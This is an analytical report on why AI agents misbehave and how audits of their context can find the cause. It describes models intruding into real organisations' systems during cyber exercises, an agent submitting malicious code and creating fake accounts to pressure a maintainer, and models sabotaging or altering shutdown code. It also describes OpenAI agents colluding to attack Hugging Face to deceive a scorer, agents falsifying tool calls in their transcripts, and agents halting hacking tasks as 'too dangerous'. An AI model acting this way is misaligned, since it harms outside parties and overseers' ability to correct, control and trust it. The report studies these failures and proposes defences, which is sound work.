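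Evidence that the company was real did affect this model's behavior. The model backed off in none of the reruns when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and in all of them when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

The experiment with a permitted exit gives the July view more support. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible and the model gave a valid reason. When they resampled from the point where the model found its target down, it quit within four turns every time. When they resampled from the later period of deliberation, it quit within 10 turns 40 per cent of the time. The model was told both that it could quit and that nobody would hold it against it, so the test doesn't separate the effects of these two assurances. The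 results still suggest that much of this intrusion depended on an impossible task with no way out.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to take such an exit. After making its target unreachable, it recognised that it couldn't complete the task and issued a command to abort. A misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness made this attempt and seven more fail. The model then searched further and broke into an outside system. It never described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning, though it usually treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, partly because the model tried to quit.

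### A target that Opus 4.7 knew was real

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. It immediately described the company's website as real. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked whether this was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89 per cent of the time. When they asked separately whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. Its most common explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers.

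The model inferred permission from the similar name and from being able to reach the site from the exercise. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. But when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

The researchers then tested evidence of reality and evidence about permission separately.

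| What the researchers added to the context | Runs that engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner from the company forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In most of the runs that continued after the banner, Claude only read pages or data. In about 2 per cent of all runs with the banner, it tried to change something or get past a security check.

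The July account, in which models went wrong because they falsely believed the systems were simulated, therefore does not fit Opus 4.7. The more important omission from its input was a statement of scope. The model was also reckless, because it copied people's data without first considering whether it had specific permission, although it could see that it had none as soon as someone asked.

### The same context with other models

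Models that received the same false statement behaved differently, which suggests that the statement alone was not enough to produce these intrusions. Anthropic resampled nine models from the moment in Mythos 5's transcript when it committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn about 23 per cent of the time, while most of the others declined at least half the time. The first row of the table shows this result for Mythos 5 and two newer models, and the other rows come from new simulated tasks.

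| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to proceed from Mythos 5's transcript | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Took a severely harmful action in a simulated capture-the-flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave a simulated sandbox in ordinary technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The differences in the first row must come from the models, because the context was the same. Newer models were not better in every case. On the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. In the sandbox test, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often than Mythos 5 did, at 70 per cent.

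Anthropic found no single root cause, but part of the difference may come from training. The company had built training tasks that contained a legitimate obstacle and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final Mythos 5's training because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

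### An intrusion without the mistaken connection

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, is a useful comparison because the institute deliberately gave the models internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times across several models and attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5.

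In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the moment before the model submitted the code. They condensed its history into a summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then continued each run for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

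In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, a single explicit line always stopped the original plan. That line was in the latest tool result, and the researchers observed only a few turns. The institute's additions were in a summary that also contained contrary statements, and its runs were much longer. Anthropic's scope reminder became less effective, which suggests that these differences matter.

The institute also found faulty inferences like those in Anthropic's transcript. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file's likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should not have changed the model's estimate.

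Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they said doing so would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

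### How far to trust the experiments

Language models graded most of the outputs in Anthropic's study, and the researchers could not check them all. The researchers trust differences between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient usually affects both conditions. The difference between 90 and 40 per cent for the scope reminder is therefore more reliable than either figure alone.

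In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool results, which may have differed from what real systems would return. The reruns also kept the earlier part of each transcript. By action 67, Mythos 5 had already gotten out of the exercise, so some of its later misconduct may have continued what was already in its context.

Anthropic's new simulated tasks avoid that problem by starting from scratch, but in every run where the model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The testing software was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 82 per cent is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way in actual use.

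Anthropic was also investigating its own product. Its reassessment is more credible because it is less flattering than the July post. The UK institute reached similar conclusions about biased reasoning, although the two groups shared findings as they worked. In September Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, but they assessed a different document and did not investigate the incidents.

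### What remains of the July view

The false statement probably contributed to the intrusions, at least those by Mythos 5 and the internal research model, but it does not explain them by itself. Other models often stopped in the same context, and Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in the British test, where nobody had left the connection open by mistake.

The July view is still right about prevention. If the machines had been offline, as everyone intended, no model could have reached a real organisation through them, and Anthropic still said so in September. Clear instructions would probably have prevented most of the harm too. A note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 completely, and a working exit would probably have ended the runs of the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6. Whether Mythos 5 would have stopped is less certain, because three attacks followed the words "DO NOT ATTACK".

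This is consistent with the September diagnosis. Correcting either the exercise or the model's behaviour could have prevented the harm, as in Shah's example of a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. An operator can seal a network much sooner than a developer can retrain a model, but sealing the network does not change how the model will behave on a task that requires internet access.

The most direct test of the false statement would be to correct only that sentence in the original prompt and rerun the exercise from the beginning. Anthropic did not report doing this. It edited the evidence after the statement had influenced the model's plan and history, so its results measure the effect of what the model read at that point and could miss much of the statement's total effect.

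Correcting the sentence might not have been enough, because a prompt that accurately told Opus 4.7 it had internet access could have strengthened its assumption that any system it could reach was in scope. In August Anthropic advised its testing partners to state the scope of every exercise and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The prompts in the four incidents made a claim. A model that finds a working connection can dismiss the claim as a mistake or decide that the connection is fake, but an instruction to stay off the internet applies in either case.

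## How much misbehaviour comes from what agents cannot see rather than from their aims?

Anthropic's July and September explanations of the Claude intrusions both fit the same list of actions. The shop agent could likewise have made its false promise because it didn't know about the delay or because it wanted to please the customer.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. Their model has two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes every bias and error along the way.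 The resulting behaviour is a policy π, which gives an action for every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly and tries to infer its reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but that does not help here. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

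(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who wants R and pursues it sensibly therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. The second description is only slightly longer than the first, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject it. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to act this way, are even simpler than the reasonable one. These results depend on how one measures simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they hold for any reasonable measure.

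The mathematics also applies to AI agents, and it limits what resampling can achieve, because the observer in the proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arose. Rerunning an agent from edited contexts reveals more of its policy, but even the whole policy would not identify its aims. The observer has to add an assumption, for instance that the model understands the sentence "this system belongs to someone else" when it receives it. Most people would accept that assumption, and the experiments on Claude rely on it. But two auditors who start from different assumptions could still disagree after any number of reruns.

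### The share of failures that a repair removes

A developer who can't establish what an agent wanted can still measure how often it would have failed with better information. If F_original is the failure rate with the original contexts and F_repaired is the rate after some repair, then

removable share = (F_original − F_repaired) / F_original

For the late parcel, this calculation gave 83 per cent for a single decision. Applied to a representative sample of decisions, it estimates what share of a class of failures the repair would prevent. It requires no assumption about the agent's aims.

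In this invented example, the shop's agent makes a false promise in 100 of every 1,000 conversations. The shop reruns the same conversations three times, each time with a different repair.

| Repair | False promises per 1,000 | Removable share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Restore missing facts | 45 | 55% |
| Clarify the instructions | 75 | 25% |
| Use a model that checks before it promises | 25 | 75% |

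The shares add up to 155 per cent because 55 of the 100 failures had two causes, and the table counts each of them twice. In 40 of these, a fact was missing and the model guessed instead of checking, so either supplying the fact or making the model check would have prevented the false promise. The other 15 required both an unclear instruction and a model that guessed. The shop and its critics could therefore both be right if the shop blamed missing facts for 55 per cent of its false promises and the critics blamed the model for 75 per cent.

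Shares can also add up to less than 100 per cent. Suppose the order record omits the delay and an old note in the agent's memory also lists delivery for Friday. If the shop adds the delay to the record, the agent may still rely on the note. If the shop deletes the note instead, the agent still has a record that lists Friday. Neither repair works alone, so each has a share of zero, although the two together would prevent the failure. The Shapley value, which Shah used to divide responsibility between two steps, would make the shares add up to the combined effect, but only by splitting joint effects by convention.

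The removable share also depends on how explicit the repair is. The shop could restore "delayed: true" or add "This order will not arrive on Friday, and you must tell the customer so." The second version includes an instruction as well as the missing fact, so it might work even on a model that would have ignored the field. In the experiments on Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion, the removable share was 3 per cent for evidence that the company was real, 67 per cent for the company's own warning and 100 per cent for a prohibition from the operator.

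### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 researchers disagreed about a similar series of repairs. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs so that it could continue. Some models did this even when their instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down".

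One possible explanation was that the models had something like a survival drive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested another: that the models did not know whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted a run as a failure if the model did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, even if it only looked at the shutdown script.

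| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 93% |
| Allow a shutdown if one is announced | 16% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 0% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 0% |

The removable share was therefore about 83 per cent for the first clarification and 100 per cent for the fuller one. The last two sets of instructions also stopped all resistance by o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, all three models complied every time, as expected if they had resisted only to finish the task.

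Gemini may also have misunderstood the shutdown message. In a third of the failed runs with the original instructions, its written reasoning shows it considering whether the message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. They did not rule out a weak preference for staying on, and they expected resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

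Palisade's later study weakens the case that clearer instructions are always enough. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the study, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 needed a much stronger instruction. The table gives the removable shares as ranges because each model's starting rate could be anywhere from 88 to 95 per cent.

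| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with resistance | Removable share |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with a shutdown | 72% | 18–24% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | 67% | 24–29% |
| Shutdown takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% | 98% |

The middle row is the most informative because Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs even though the instruction had already settled the conflict between the shutdown and the maths problems. Ambiguity is a good explanation for the behaviour of GPT-5 and o3, but a poor one for Grok 4's.

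Thorstad nevertheless considers the study weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The study used one harmless task, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda had removed resistance with clearer instructions. Palisade Research has since tried a different task in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, where a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol in a room with a large shutdown button. In 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 physical ones, the model saw someone press the button and altered the shutdown code or took other steps to keep running. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not end it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent.

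The two groups disagree less than their results might suggest. Replying to the Google DeepMind work, a member of Palisade said the group had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and also thought that a drive to complete tasks explained much of it. The member disputed only the claim that clear instructions remove the behaviour in every model, and added that a large enough search will find prompts that remove almost any behaviour, so finding one is weak evidence about the model's motives.

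Whether a drive to complete tasks is reassuring remains in dispute. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so an agent that removes obstacles to its current task could resist shutdown in many situations without valuing its own survival. Nanda answers that if models take their goals from their instructions, developers can also write limits into those instructions, which would be much harder with a model that had lasting goals of its own. Grok 4's results show that such limits may need very emphatic wording.

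### What OpenAI's agents knew when they attacked Hugging Face

The shutdown tests were artificial and harmless, but in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and messages. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not pay for the assessment, but it provided free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

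The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden flag. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their instructions said to use only the specified vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

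The agents lacked two important pieces of information. First, the instructions gave no sign that a task could be impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, although they did not intend this. Many agents worked out that their own task was impossible.

Second, the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags they had obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI did not use such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive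 the scorer they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it as a reason.

The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack joined in. One declined because it considered the activity malicious, and a few others limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in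 which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent tried to.

### How far misunderstanding explains the attack

Nobody measured how much of the misbehaviour in this incident would have gone away if the agents' beliefs had been corrected. The investigators had no access to the internal model, so they could not correct a belief and rerun the agents. Their account does suggest what different repairs might have done.

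If the agents had known that nobody would check their transcripts, many might have submitted their flags and had no reason to attack Hugging Face, so their false belief that someone would check could explain much of the attack. But correcting that belief would have worked by making it easier to cheat. It might have prevented a large share of the failures if "failure" means attacking an outside company, but almost none if it means obtaining the flag in a forbidden way.

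A better fix would be to tell the agents that a task might be impossible and let them report this without penalty. In many reruns, the internal Claude model ended the run by taking a similar option. This fix might have prevented much of the cheating as well as the attack, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Stating the rules more clearly would probably have helped less, because the agents already discussed the main rule at length and worked hard to get around it.

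The message board is harder to classify. Agents there received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. An OpenAI researcher noted that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain their willingness to join. The investigation did not cover the models' training, so it could not test this explanation.

The evidence also has limitations. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about and made errors they did not notice for some time. Copies of that model also labelled the 100 agents' motives, and the team did not have time to check the labels carefully.

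The agents had also falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so the command in the transcript was not the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. The falsification did not hide anything the agents received, so an auditor could still have an accurate record of the model's input but an inaccurate one of its actions. In most of the earlier cases in which logs misled investigators, the record of the input was wrong.

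### Incident counts and what they leave out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. It sorts the cases into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
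- It got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

These categories describe what Claude did, not why, so they don't show how much of the misbehaviour came from each cause. A model might submit a real form because it mistakes the site for a test, or because it is trying to finish a task and doesn't consider who will receive the form. The last two categories seem less likely to result from missing information, since a model that works around a restriction has usually encountered it. But the model may still have misunderstood the restriction's purpose, for example by mistaking a deliberate limit for a technical fault.

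Counts of serious incidents don't give a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four intrusions into real systems. After finding the fourth, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding another incident as severe. Four in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because the search deliberately included many kinds of run besides cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5's 9 in 43 from the British test isn't a general rate either, because it comes from a single exercise in which, as Anthropic notes, the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

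The four intrusions also can't show how often false information causes misconduct, because they all involved the same false statement about the network. A comparison would need similar runs in which the statement was true or absent. Broader collections of agent failures avoid this problem but mostly cover ordinary mistakes. *Aegis*, for example, calculates its shares from failed bookings and database tasks, not from harmful or forbidden conduct.

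The evidence therefore doesn't support any general percentage for how much misbehaviour comes from missing or false information. To estimate one, researchers would need a representative sample of runs in which agents misbehaved, a fixed definition of misbehaviour and a standard way to supply or correct the information. They would then have to rerun the agents with and without that fix. The result would still apply only to those models and tasks, and subtracting it from 100% would not give the share of misbehaviour that better-behaved models could remove.

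### Faults in the setup and the duty to stop

Many alarming cases began with a fault in the setup. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, Anthropic told models they had no internet access when they did, and Palisade's first prompts left the priority of shutdown unclear. Such faults seem common. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found various misconfigurations that the models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It makes sense to look for these faults first because they are usually quick to correct. It would also be unfair to conclude from a confusing test that a model has a lasting wish to cause harm.

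The opposing argument is that agents will always have incomplete information, so a well-aligned agent should recognise when it is uncertain and stop or ask. A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that an action is wrong, h the cost if it is, and c the cost of checking first. If checking always reveals the answer, the agent should check whenever

c < q × h

Suppose that one in ten of the shop's orders is late, a false promise costs £20 and a second lookup costs 50 pence. The expected cost of promising without checking is 0.1 × £20 = £2, so the agent should look the order up again, even if only one order in 30 is late. The agent can work this out without the missing "delayed" field if it knows roughly how often orders are late.

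By the same rule, Mythos 5 should have stopped even if there was only a modest chance that its target was real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such doubt, because many had already written that the attack was out of scope. They therefore had a stronger reason to stop than a model that sincerely believes it is in a simulation.

The argument also has limits, because an agent can only ask about a risk it has some reason to suspect, and an agent that lost a rule during compaction may have no sign that the rule ever existed. The agent also needs someone to ask. One of OpenAI's agents recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face, considered notifying someone and wrote "No user." The setup was at fault for not providing an obvious person to contact, but according to Wijk and colleagues, agents that had such thoughts did not look for another way to report the problem.

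Developers can test this disposition by leaving the gap in the agent's view, giving the agent an easy way to ask, and counting how often it asks before acting. They would also need runs in which nothing is missing, because an agent that asks before every step would do well on the first test but be of little use.

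## How can audits of what agents see be made systematic?

Most of the investigations described so far began after something had gone wrong, and each team worked out its own method. A company that runs agents every day needs a routine its staff can repeat, and it needs to automate much of it because nobody has time to read every transcript.

### One failure from start to finish

In this invented example, an online shop keeps its payment settings in one file. A developer asks a coding agent to add Swiss francs to the list of currencies. The agent reads the file at step 6, when the refund limit is £500. While the agent is on step 11, a colleague worried about fraud lowers the limit to £50. At step 19, the agent overwrites the whole file with an edited version of its earlier copy, which adds Swiss francs but also restores the £500 limit. The tests pass, and the shop pays several large refunds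 before anyone notices. To a developer reading the project's history, the agent seems to have reversed a security measure.

The team first lists what the agent needed to know at step 19: the current contents of the file, any rules about payment settings, and the result of the tests. It writes this list from the task description before opening the log, to avoid hindsight bias.

Next, the team retrieves the model's exact input at each step from its harness, and the state of the environment at the same moments from the file's version history. It compares the two at every decision, because a difference can arise long before it causes harm.

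| Step | Model's input | Environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: agent reads the file | Limit of £500 | Limit of £500 | None |
| 12: harness compacts the history | No mention of the rule "never change refund limits without approval" | The rule still applies | Missing rule |
| 15: agent runs the tests | First and last 128 lines of the output | 400 lines of output | Cut output |
| 19: agent writes the file | Limit of £500 | Limit of £50 | Stale version |

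The team flags three differences, but any of them may be harmless. A developer reads the lines missing at step 15, finds that all those tests passed, and rules out that difference. For the other two, the team restores the files and history from just before step 19, edits the context, and reruns the agent.

| Context at step 19 | Runs | Runs that put the limit back to £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 17 |
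| With the missing rule restored | 20 | 16 |
| With the current file added | 20 | 1 |
| With an unrelated file of the same length added | 20 | 17 |

The stale copy was almost certainly the cause. Restoring the rule made little difference because the agent did not know it was changing the limit.

Changing the harness is a more dependable fix than telling the agent to reread files before writing, because the agent might not always comply. Before each write, the harness compares a hash of the file on disk with a hash of the version the agent last read. If they differ, it blocks the write and returns the current version. The check has to cover shell commands as well as the editing tool, because the agent can overwrite files with either. The team also makes the harness restate the payment rules after every compaction, since losing them could cause another failure, though it did not cause this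 one.

Finally, the team keeps the case as a regression test and reruns it after every change to check that the fault has not returned. One part tests only the harness. A script changes a file between a read and a write, then confirms that the write fails. This needs no model and takes less than a second. The other part runs the agent from step 6 and checks that the finished file has both Swiss francs and the £50 limit. The team repeats this part because the model's choices vary. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). Another version of the test, in which nobody else edits the file, checks that the repair does not block ordinary work.

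*agent-xray*, a small open-source tool, already combines these steps. It rebuilds the "decision surface" at each step, checks which of 14 kinds of information a trace contains, and saves runs for comparison with later ones. It also grades runs on how orderly they were, so a run with the top grade can still have the wrong answer. The sample trace in its instructions records how many messages the model received but not their text. A team could not have discovered from such a trace that the rule about refund limits was missing.

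### What ordinary code can check

Code can find all three differences in the refund case without a model. It can also test some of a prompt's statements about the environment.

| Difference | Check by code | Question for a human or model reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cut output | Compare the raw output with the text in the request | Did the missing part matter? |
| Missing rule | Search each new summary for the exact wording of every stored rule | Does a paraphrase keep the rule's meaning? |
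| Stale version | Compare hashes of the file at reading and writing | Does the change affect this task? |
| False statement about the environment | Test the claim before the run, for example by trying to reach an outside website | Does the prompt suggest something false without stating it? |

The last check could have prevented the Claude intrusions, because a script that tried to open an outside web page from the practice machine could have exposed the false statement in the prompts. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. It also wants the model under test to try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. These attempts can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to write a script for.

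Code checks take little enough compute to run at every step, and text in the agent's context cannot manipulate them. However, they can only compare things that someone has listed. If the developers had never written down the shop's refund rule, no script could have detected that it was missing.

### State-transfer auditing

Shah and Kathrotia (November 2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose building such checks into the harness. They treat an agent as a system with four stores: the context, the full history of the session, a long-term memory, and the environment. A state transfer is any movement of information between or within these stores, and they identify eight kinds:

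- an observation brings text or images from the environment into the context;
- context assembly adds rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories;
- compaction shortens the history;
- a memory write saves something for later sessions;
- consolidation merges saved memories;
- an action changes the environment;
- a rollback restores an earlier state;
- delegation passes a task to another agent.

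A transfer can go wrong by admitting content that nobody has checked, by losing something in a rewrite, or by restoring only part of an earlier state. When restoration is incomplete, even the stored request may not show everything that influenced the model. For example, after a failed attempt, a harness may restore the files and delete the attempt from the history while the server keeps a processed copy of the deleted text in its cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which this leftover copy changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep the same server state after an abandoned attempt.

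At each transfer, the harness writes a short record with the source of each passage, hashes of the content before and after, any approval the action relied on, and the results of the checks. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, and the harness stores the records where the agent can't change them.

For compaction, the record lists the user's rules and identifiers such as file names, and shows which ones the summary kept. Code compares the identifiers, and a model judges whether each rule survives in the summary, even if reworded. Code then blocks or repairs any summary that is missing a rule. The harness compiles the list of rules from the user's messages before outside text enters the context, so a malicious web page cannot alter it.

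Shah and Kathrotia tested a Python version on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs per kind. The faults included summaries that dropped a rule, approvals that the agent reused after a rollback, and web content with a forged source label.

| Record available | Faults detected | False alarms in clean runs | Correct origin step |
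|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the style of OpenTelemetry | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Code checks found 110 of the 120 faults. The ten they missed were all summaries that kept every identifier but lost a rule in paraphrasing. The model check found eight of these. The most useful field for locating faults was the source of each passage. Leaving it out reduced the share of correctly located origins from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent. Leaving out the before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text reduced it only to 83.3 per cent.

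These results are close to a best case, because the same researchers designed the records and chose the faults. Real failures will include kinds they didn't think of. In the refund case, their system would have recorded the lost rule, which was harmless. It would also have stored a hash of the file as the agent read it, but their list of checks doesn't include comparing that hash with the file at the moment of writing. The 120 clean runs produced no false alarms, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5 per cent. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live agents.

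The overhead was small. Recording and checking by code took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full text that the records refer to and the model check, which requires an extra model call at each compaction. Agents that work from screenshots need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand transfers, because an old screen can't be recovered from a hash and the images themselves must be stored.

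### Reading traces at scale

Some questions require reading the transcript, such as whether an instruction was ambiguous or whether an agent gave up too early. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe how to investigate such questions across thousands of transcripts in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose Inspect framework runs evaluations and stores their logs in a common format. A companion library, Scout, lets researchers search these logs and run scanners over them. A scanner can be a few lines of code that look for an error message, or a model with written instructions about what to find.

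Their example began with surprisingly low scores on hacking exercises. The researchers collected 1,247 transcripts from four models and read some of the failures. In several, the agent had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A scanner for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models refuse in many ways. They then had a model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On a validation set of 400 transcripts, it chose the right category 99 per cent of the time. Only one researcher had labelled that set, which may be acceptable for refusals, which are easy to recognise, but would not be for subtler behaviour.

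Dubois and colleagues also describe mistakes that models make when reading transcripts. Some continue the agent's task instead of assessing it, and others report things that the transcript does not contain. Asking the model to cite the relevant lines makes these false reports less common and easier to catch. For human review, the researchers recommend runs that hit a limit, runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, and a sample of runs in which the scanner found nothing. A team needs that sample to estimate how much the scanner misses.

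### Faults that scores had hidden

Benchmarks usually report only whether an agent passed or failed each task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and must follow the company's policy. The researchers used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing agents' behaviour, to give two models the full transcript of each failed run, the policy and the official answer. The models then judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers also checked every task themselves afterwards.

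The audit found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the last eight had errors in the data, tools or grading. In one of those last eight, the customer's reservation and the flight database gave different dates. In another, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the seat. An agent that fails such a task may have reasoned correctly from what it received.

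Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. These figures imply that agents had solved only 1.6 per cent of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. Part of the increase arises because the researchers began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, but they name a specific fault in each task they removed.

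Scores also hid differences between agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy prohibited.

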